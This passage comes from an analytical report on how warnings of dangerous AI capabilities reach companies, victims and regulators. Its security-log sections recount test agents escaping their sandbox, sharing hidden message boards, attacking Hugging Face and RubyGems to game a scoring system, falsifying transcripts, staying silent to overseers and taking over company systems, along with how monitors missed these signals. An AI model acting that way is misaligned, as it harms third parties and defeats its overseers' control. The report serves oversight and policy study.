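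Tarreau also mentioned that daily duplicate reports were new, with two people reporting the same bug, possibly using different tools. Linux kernel documentation now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as already public, because several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day.

Duplicate reports show that an ability has become common. When strangers keep finding the same flaws, their tools probably explain much of their success, whereas a single brilliant report may reflect its author's skill. The overlap can also give a rough estimate of how many flaws the tools can find. Suppose, with invented figures, that one group finds 40 flaws, another finds 30, and 12 appear in both sets. The second group has found 30 percent of the first group's flaws. If it also found 30 percent of all the flaws such tools can find, the total is 30/0.3 = 100, and 42 are still unreported.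 The true total is probably higher, because similar tools tend to find the same easy bugs. Maintainers could publish weekly duplicate counts without revealing details that would help an attacker.

### How companies and databases collect reports

Companies collect user reports mainly through rating buttons, support desks and reward schemes. As Bing showed, ratings measure satisfaction, and support staff can only pass on what they understand. Reward schemes reach more skilled people, but companies set their scope in advance, and a scheme for product security flaws may have no category for a new model capability. Social media has none of these limits, and the chess and photograph discoveries appeared there within days, along with a great many exaggerated claims.

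Incident databases try to keep a lasting public record. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, covers harm, or near harm, in which an AI system allegedly played a part. Anyone can submit links, usually to news stories, and editors group the stories about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which uses software to find and sort relevant news articles.

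Both are useful for studying how often a known kind of failure recurs. They are poorly suited to early warning because a journalist usually has to cover an incident before it is entered. In November 2022, there was no news coverage of Gupta's complaint for either kind of system to find. A new ability that has not yet hurt anyone may not count as an incident, which would rule out the chess and step-by-step discoveries. A database that also took dated forum posts and maintainers' comments would catch some signals sooner, but its editors would have many more false alarms to check.

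### Why dangerous abilities rarely surface this way

Safeguards hide some of the evidence. If a model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, an ordinary user doesn't learn whether it could. The people who get past the safeguards are either researchers, who may well report what they find, or people who want the answer, who have good reason to keep quiet. Criminal misuse more often comes to light because the provider or the victim detects it.

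A large volume of use helps detection only if users can recognise what they see, as the earlier rare-prompt calculation showed. Millions of people could judge o3's guesses about holiday photographs, but few could tell a workable plan for a biological weapon from a plausible wrong one. Those few are unlikely to be asking a public chatbot for such a plan.

A real jump can also overwhelm the people who would report it. On one day in May 2026, curl received 18 security reports, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to the email of May 18, 2026. A team that can assess seven reports a week but receives ten would have 30 waiting after ten weeks, and a new report would then wait more than four weeks before anyone opened it. An alarming report would wait as long as the others unless somebody spotted it on arrival.

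The maintainers responded partly by refusing reports. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July, a pause of just over 33 days that Stenberg announced beforehand in *curl summer of bliss*. In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds had called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", mainly because of duplicates, as Tom's Hardware reported. Recorded kernel vulnerabilities were still rising steeply in September, according to TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026).

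According to Stenberg, curl has asked people since October 26 to report flaws of low or medium severity publicly, and it keeps only the serious ones private. Outsiders can now follow minor reports more easily, but they still cannot see the ones that matter most for public safety.

The remaining gap is unreleased models, which have no public users. Recipients may still see such a model's work, because a company can send it out while keeping the model secret, for example by reporting flaws the model found in other people's software. The software's maintainers might then have the first outside evidence of a jump without knowing that the model exists. Software projects could ask anyone who sends an AI-assisted report to name the model and say whether it is public. Some people would lie or refuse, but a run of excellent reports from an unnamed internal model would be a good reason to call the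 developer.

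## Security logs and the organisations that were attacked

When an AI agent breaks into an organisation's computers, the organisation gets evidence of the agent's abilities without running a test. Its computers automatically keep dated logs of logins, commands and network connections. If the agent was running inside a developer's own test, the developer has logs too, often including the agent's written reasoning. In 2026, both kinds of log recorded agents from OpenAI and Anthropic breaking into real organisations. People took from a couple of days to half a year or more to work out what the logs meant.

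### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In this test, an agent must turn a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents instead left messages for one another on an internal server, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

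Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. The date Hugging Face cut off access comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed or did what | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | 46 before |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's responders to the hacking test, which they allow to continue | 14 before |
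| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that somebody has taken administrator control of the internal server | 6 before |
| July 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 0 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access | 2 after |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 after |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data | 6 after |
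| July 19 | OpenAI's monitoring raises a new alert | 8 after |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were the intruders | 9 after |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | 10 after |

OpenAI made the connection 55 days after its team's sighting in May, 23 days after the June alert and 15 days after the outage investigation. Somebody at the company had seen part of the problem on each of those occasions.

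The agents seen in May were in training and had different tasks from the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, so the sighting was a warning about a recurring behaviour rather than the start of the attack. When OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks and shared data without permission more often as training went on. A regular count of either behaviour might have shown the trend before the summer.

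The responders in June worked out that agents in the hacking test were using the internal server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert from one may look like a sign that the test is working.

In July the responders found a serious compromise and treated it as a flaw in the server. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, blocked the weak points and told the software's maker. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem. The company restarted the hacking tests on July 7. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came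 online. They had a new message board by that afternoon.

The repair had closed one route out, but the agents still had the goal of getting out and could look for another. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. One OpenAI team had seen the messages 40 days before the outage investigation, and the company's responders had seen them eight days before it. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

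The length of the detection delay depends on the ability in question. Agents could get out of their test environment by May 26 at the latest, but OpenAI did not grasp how serious that was until July 20, at least 55 days later. On July 11, agents first showed that they could break into a company with its own security staff, and OpenAI recognised this nine days later. The public heard within a day of that, so nearly all of the delay came before anyone understood how serious these abilities were.

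### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face noticed much faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in security alerts, but does not give the time of the first alert. The Record reports that the agents spent more than two and a half days inside, so detection took at most about that long.

The attack began on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

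It also recognised from the volume of activity that the intruder was an AI. The logs showed thousands of separate actions from many short-lived machines. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or roughly 150 an hour, day and night. A human team could not easily keep up that rate.

Hugging Face used its own AI agents to read this many records and did "in hours what would usually take days". The commercial models it tried first would not process real attack commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. A victim without a suitable model ready might have needed several more days to understand what had happened.

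Hugging Face did not know whose AI had attacked it. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable model without any. The attack actually came from OpenAI's own testing. For five days, the public had an accurate account of what the AI did but no hint of who was behind the attack. An official acting on that account would probably have looked for criminals and had no particular reason to question OpenAI.

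The two companies needed each other's records to find the answer. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those passwords because of the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation.

The companies had been in contact three days earlier, but OpenAI was asking only whether it was a victim. If Hugging Face had already found the server name by July 17, a routine exchange of such details would have solved the mystery that day. The delay mattered because agents were still active inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on July 19 the agents gained administrator control over part of the company's cloud systems.

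### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI asked two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

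Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved because the flaw they were supposed to exploit did not allow a working attack. They looked for a way to fool the scoring system instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that system worked. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one, so reviewers without time to read every transcript could have started with those from unsolved tasks.

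The attack also revealed an ability that tests of single agents would probably have missed. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached several milestones even long-running agents of similar ability could not have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments the group could learn from. Most of the evaluations described earlier measure what one agent can do. The logs gave the first good evidence of what hundreds could do together against a real company that, unlike AISI's simulated networks, had defenders.

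None of the agents warned anybody. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, although many recognised, and often wrote in their reasoning, that hacking real companies was not part of their assignment. OpenAI was recording that reasoning, but until then it had concentrated its automated monitoring of reasoning on employees' use of coding agents, not on research tests like this one.

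A log is weaker evidence if the intruder can change it. The agents worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts because they expected the scoring system to read them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications, such as one command made to look like another, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors finally see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records or different attempts. In either case, the victim's own logs are a useful check, since an agent would have to alter both sets of logs in the same way.

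The inquiry has limits that affect what it can show about who knew what and when. OpenAI restricted it to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the sighting in May and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI also excluded its response and its plans for improvement. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so OpenAI's account of its missed warnings has no outside confirmation, though it is embarrassing enough that the company had little reason to invent it.

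The researchers also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they marked. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their decisions about the text.

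### Attacks that nobody connected to AI for months

RubyGems, a site where programmers share code written in the Ruby language, encountered OpenAI's agents before Hugging Face did. On May 11, 2026, the security company Mend flagged more than 120 malicious packages on the site, according to its article *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*. RubyGems suspended new sign-ups while it cleaned up. In Cybersecurity Help's *RubyGems temporarily suspends new account sign-ups due to malicious attack*, a board member of Ruby Central, the organisation behind the site, calls the incident a "coordinated spam-publishing campaign".

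RubyGems noticed the attack almost at once and responded sensibly, but it did not know that the attackers were AI agents. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) connected the attack to AI agents on September 11, 123 days later. The paper attributes hundreds of packages to the agents. Mend counted tens of thousands within a day, so it is unclear whether the agents were behind all of them.

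Willison (2026) lists the evidence in a note on their findings. Many packages had "oai" in a name or an author's details, and the code looked as if an AI had written it. The agents had also used similar tricks to collect the same kind of files as agents that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. Willison found this last piece of evidence the most convincing, but it became available only in September.

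*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx and colleagues, 2026), published on September 4, reported about 18,000 agent posts on a small German wiki run by volunteers. The wiki's owner had noticed something and had been deleting posts, and Von Arx and colleagues believe that OpenAI had noticed too. Within a week of publication, three of the report's authors had recognised the RubyGems packages as another example. Intelligence analysts distinguish an indicator, which is a pattern to look for, from an indication, which is evidence that fits it. The RubyGems logs had held the indication since May, but the indicator came from the September report.

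OpenAI had not told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison pointed out that OpenAI either could not find the attack in its own records or knew and kept quiet. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, supports the first explanation. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI employees realised their AI was responsible only after the outside researchers had found it. By then, 52 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack and began searching for related activity.

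The same story reports that in September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as May 13. That was 59 days before the break-in, 68 days before OpenAI recognised its agents as the intruders, and about four months before the researcher found the activity. OpenAI had already disclosed that its agents used somebody's exposed password to look for a biology file, but other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents had probed further than OpenAI disclosed.

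Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the probing in May could have prevented the July attack. That is possible, but neither the researchers nor OpenAI found evidence that the two were connected, so stopping one would not necessarily have stopped the other. An OpenAI team saw agents on the internet about two weeks after the probing, and the tests continued, so another sighting would have helped only if it had reached somebody willing to stop the tests.

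Outsiders could investigate this because the agents had left so many traces on public websites. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* used only public information but uncovered behaviour that nobody had reported. That method fails if an intruder leaves traces only in private systems. Tom Hegel, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, wants AI developers to release more data when their agents affect other people's systems. A list of the addresses and account names that test agents had used would let any organisation search its own logs for them, and would reveal little about how the models work.

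### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases in 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release.

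The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so a record of it had existed for three to four months before the public heard about it. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing, so if Anthropic had waited for complaints, it would have learned of one intrusion at most.

The intrusions were also rare. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's figure of six runs across the three incidents, or about one run in 23,500. Reviewers reading runs at random would need to read about 55,000, or 39 percent of the total, to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the six. Spot checks are therefore nearly useless for this kind of event, and a company has to search every run.

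Anthropic's full search, which used AI agents to go through the transcripts quickly, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic says it found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They contained a fourth intrusion, carried out in January 2026 by an early version of Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The intrusion happened before Mythos Preview went into internal use, so Anthropic already had a record of a model breaking into a real organisation before the jump in capability that alarmed governments that spring.

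The four incidents are not fully independent, because all of them occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Because of a misunderstanding, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, and it treated real systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often knew that they had left their test environment. Both sets of logs are evidence of the ability to break in, but they differ as evidence of what a model would do if it knew the target was real.

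A test by AISI in July casts some doubt on the reassuring explanation. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. AISI had left the model with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. AISI said the incident caused no harm, and published an investigation in October. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real use.

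Meta has also disclosed an incident of its own. Public bodies and private companies can evidently make the same mistake, and an independent evaluator needs to watch its own logs as carefully as the model's scores.

### Catching customers who misuse a model

Developers have had more success spotting attacks by their customers. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced they had acted against five state-linked hacking groups, which had used AI for small jobs such as translation, research and fixing code. OpenAI judged that its models gave the groups little they could not get from other tools. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment.

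In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it later linked, with high confidence, to the Chinese state. The hackers used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with humans stepping in only for a few important decisions.

Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing the accounts, warning the affected organisations and contacting the authorities as it went. It told the public on November 13, about two months after detection. The affected organisations therefore heard much sooner than the public, whereas RubyGems waited four months to learn who had attacked it. Anthropic did not publish the campaign's start date, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took.

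This channel worked well partly because a provider can see one customer attack thirty organisations, while each organisation sees only its own network. Anthropic also had staff whose job was to look for misuse. OpenAI had similar protections for its products in 2026. OpenAI says they would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe, but it had not applied them to its own tests of its most capable unreleased model.

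Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report on the campaign contained few technical details that other defenders could use. The logs also needed careful reading, because Claude sometimes told the hackers that it had obtained working passwords when it had not. Anyone who believed these messages would have overestimated the model's abilities. A victim's logs are better evidence of success because they show whether a password worked.

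Providers can monitor only the models they run themselves, so if an attacker downloads a model and runs it on private machines, the victim's logs may be the only evidence. Hugging Face had to consider that possibility in July because it could not tell from its records which model it was facing.

### From an alert to a decision

Logs are a very good record of what a system did and when. OpenAI's list of events is accurate to the minute and includes successes that no test was designed to measure. But an outage, a pile of spam packages or a network scan has many ordinary explanations. Staff at OpenAI and RubyGems examined records of such events promptly and either accepted an ordinary explanation or decided the matter was not serious enough to interrupt the work.

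OpenAI's new procedure is meant to make that choice harder. Automated monitors now read agents' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes of a page that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

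The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents stole credentials and started reading the company's stored secrets. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. If the new limits had applied then, with half an hour for the notification and half an hour for the decision, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the theft.

The rule would have mattered even more on June 27, two weeks before the break-in. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have dismissed it as a false alarm, and the company would have expected them to pause the test. This assumes the system would have rated the alert serious enough to page all three teams, which it might not have done for a scan of an internal network during a hacking test.

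OpenAI says its current monitors would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so the monitors may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before. A day is also short compared with the 46 days' notice its own team had in May.

The rule will cause unnecessary pauses, but stopping an intrusion is worth losing a few hours of testing. The greater danger is that staff who face many such alerts will become quick to dismiss them as false alarms. OpenAI is building a system that would automatically stop a test if nobody answers the page, but it would not stop a test when somebody answers and decides to let it continue, as the on-call staff did in June.

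## How a warning reaches people who can act

After a tester at a company realizes that a model can do something dangerous, the warning has to pass to the company's leaders, then to a regulator, and then to ministers. As of December 2026, the law sets firm deadlines mainly for companies to notify regulators, and mostly when something has already gone wrong.

Companies set most of their own time limits for passing warnings on internally. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and Anthropic promises to share its Risk Reports promptly with its board. California adds one legal limit by requiring large developers to share anonymous safety complaints from staff with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. State regulators may pass a company's report on to other parts of government, but they have no deadline.

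### What triggers a report in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

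- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

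A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control.

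The first three kinds of incident require actual harm, and the fourth requires deception, so a test result showing that a model could help design a biological weapon is not an incident. According to the bill's preamble, reporting should help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge", but a new capability does not by itself trigger the 15-day deadline.

It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have qualified. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company and some falsified their transcripts, but there were no reported deaths or billion-dollar losses. The agents were taking a hacking test, although OpenAI had not designed it to test whether they would deceive the company. If the attack counted and OpenAI discovered it on July 20, the deadline was August 4, two weeks after the company had told the public.

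Another duty in SB 53 can apply even when a discovery has caused no harm. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. Because the duty covers only risks from internal use, a company could reasonably leave out an ability that would be dangerous mainly in the hands of customers.

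When a large developer deploys a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Giving outsiders the model mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. Anthropic's customers were testing Mythos Preview at least 12 days before the company announced it. Whether a similar trial would trigger publication could depend on what the customers were using the model for.

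New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, so it imposed no reporting duties in December 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended text, defines a critical safety incident as California does but sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. Both states have the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

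New York's 72-hour period also starts sooner. It begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's period begins when the developer discovers the incident, which makes it easier to argue that staff had seen the evidence without understanding it. That difference could matter a great deal in a case like OpenAI's, where employees saw parts of the problem weeks before anyone put them together.

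Large developers will also have to send New York summaries of internal risk, again every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule. New York's office may forward the summaries to other governments' agencies. California's law lets officials forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but it does not expressly let them forward the summaries, which are the documents most likely to mention a new ability.

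New York will also require each large developer to name three contacts, so an official who hears a rumour about an unreleased model would at least know whom to call.

Under both laws, a large developer can face a civil penalty for breaking its own published safety framework. A company that promised in its framework to tell the government about dangerous test results would have to do so. It could later remove the promise, but would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

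### What employees may disclose

An employee in California can lawfully warn the government before the company has to. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority that their employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this but doesn't have to wait for harm to occur. This is the only way under the state's law that officials could learn of a dangerous ability on the day it is discovered without the company's consent.

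However, it protects only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to see a model do something alarming may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but having a dangerous model is not in itself against the law. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments to the bill also removed protection for contractors, who may do some of the testing.

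SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but does not mention journalists. An employee who leaks to the press would have to rely on other protections, even though the public has learned about unreleased models sooner from the press than from official channels.

If a company punishes a protected employee, the employee must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have done the same without the disclosure. The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. New York's amended act has no section on whistleblowers.

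*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger protection for staff who raise concerns. The report covers how the US government might run its own project to build AI that matches humans at every kind of thinking. Staff could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to record and resolve each one. Private companies could adopt the same arrangement.

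### The European Union

The EU has the widest powers of the three, but its rules do not clearly require developers to report a newly discovered ability. Developers must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, but discovering a dangerous ability later does not change that number.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A dangerous test result is none of these. The EU's code of practice asks companies to define levels of risk by what their models can do, but Bello points out that each company sets its own.

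The Commission has begun asking about events during testing. By mid-October 2026 it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

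Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, because a company that is still testing a model has not yet put it on the market and so its duties have not begun. One reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and agents that broke into Hugging Face were acting in the real world. This reply fits the law's purpose better than its wording, because the exception for real-world testing seems to have been written for planned trials, and OpenAI had intended its test to stay isolated.

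If the lawyers are right, the Act may not cover a jump in which a model escapes from its test environment. The Commission would then depend on companies' willingness to answer its questions. China left a similar gap in 2023, when the final version of its generative AI rules exempted unreleased systems that an earlier draft had covered, as Bello also notes.

### The US federal government

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary system for notifying the federal government about advanced models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the system does not require a licence or advance approval. Officials use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models the system covers.

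Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the order encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. With 30 days' access, officials would have had Mythos Preview by March 8, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it widely. If the government had been given 90 days' access from the start of internal use, Anthropic could not have announced the model until late May. However, both periods are counted back from a release, so neither begins if a company never plans to release the model.

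The White House issued a second order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order appears to have added no duty to report a dangerous ability. Bello objects that the new term makes warnings harder to express, because if every AI system is already called superintelligent, officials can't use the word to mark the point at which closer checks should begin.

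On the same day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

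*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors could help a problem reach a company's directors sooner. Whether they would also help it reach the government sooner depends on their contracts, since an auditor normally reports to the client.

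The Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, could become a natural place to send a warning. Trump announced it on October 4, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as its leader. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Bessent helped warn the banks about Mythos Preview in April. A warning to this group would go directly to top government officials, but a company can still choose not to send one.

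Three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more power to find out for itself. None was law as of December 4, 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when officials would be likely to learn of a new ability:

- The FRONTIER Act would give companies a federal regulator to report to, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
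- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Officials would hear before the public, though possibly long after staff began using the model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see a result almost as soon as the staff did.

The last of these would do the most to shorten the reporting delay for unreleased models, but most of its measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin around July 2028.

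### A dangerous ability on day 0

Suppose that on December 7, 2026, a large developer in California recognises that an unreleased model can break into well-defended company networks. The model has harmed nobody, and the company has no plans to release it. The company sends summaries to the state every three months, the default schedule, and sent the latest one that morning, before the result came in.

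The table gives the day by which the law would require each body to be informed. The last column uses the same scenario, except that the model also deceived the company to switch off its monitoring, seriously enough to count as a critical safety incident.

| Who hears | Dangerous ability only | Ability and deception |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board | No general deadline | No general deadline |
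| California's Office of Emergency Services | About day 90, if the company assesses the ability as a risk from internal use | Day 15 |
| New York's new office | No duty before January 1 (day 25); then perhaps day 115, in a first summary | No duty before January 1; 72 hours for incidents found after that |
| US federal government | No duty | No duty, though California may forward the report |
| European Commission | No day set for the ability alone | No day set unless serious harm results |
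| The public | No duty before deployment | No duty before deployment |

The New York date assumes that the first three-month period runs from January 1. The Commission might already know that the model exists from the notice about its training computation, but that notice would not mention the ability.

The two columns show that how soon California hears about a dangerous model depends heavily on the model's behaviour. The state might not hear about an obedient model that could break into a bank for about three months, while the company would have to report a deceptive model with the same ability within 15 days. Deception is a good reason for urgency, but the obedient model could do just as much damage if somebody stole it.

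The company could tell all these bodies on day 0, and Anthropic did voluntarily brief officials about Mythos Preview. An employee with the right job could also tell the Attorney General that day. The dates in the table assume a company that does only what the law requires, which is the case legal duties are meant to cover.

One simple change would be to require developers to report a dangerous test result even if no incident has occurred, within the same 72 hours that New York allows for reporting an incident. The Biden administration's 2023 order required developers to share the results of certain safety tests, but Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it did not require them to run particular evaluations or to report particular abilities as they emerged.

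Legislators would have to decide which results count. They could use each company's own capability thresholds, which already exist, but companies can rewrite those, as Anthropic did in May. A short list in the law, covering areas such as weapons, hacking and escape from control, would be harder to change but would go out of date faster.

### Proposals for a warning centre

A reporting rule needs recipients who can interpret the reports. Several proposals borrow from intelligence agencies, which have long experience of gathering weak signals and passing the urgent ones upwards.

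The Institute for Security and Technology proposes watching for seven indicators that people might lose control of an AI system:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own
- manipulating people
- deceiving them
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in a new situation
- gradually drifting away from its intended behaviour

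The institute says researchers have already seen each of these somewhere, so a single sighting is no longer much of a warning. Its scale instead measures how far the behaviour has spread. Level 0 means no sightings. At level 1 they occur only in research or controlled tests, at level 2 there are isolated cases in real use, and at level 3 several real cases follow a consistent pattern. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or three or more indicators in one case. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures no longer work.

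The Hugging Face attack is difficult to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents took resources without permission, falsified records, evaded attempts to contain them and harmed a real company, which suggests level 4. An analyst who went by where the agents were running would have rated the attack far lower than one who went by what they did. A centre using the scale would need a rule for tests that spill into the real world.

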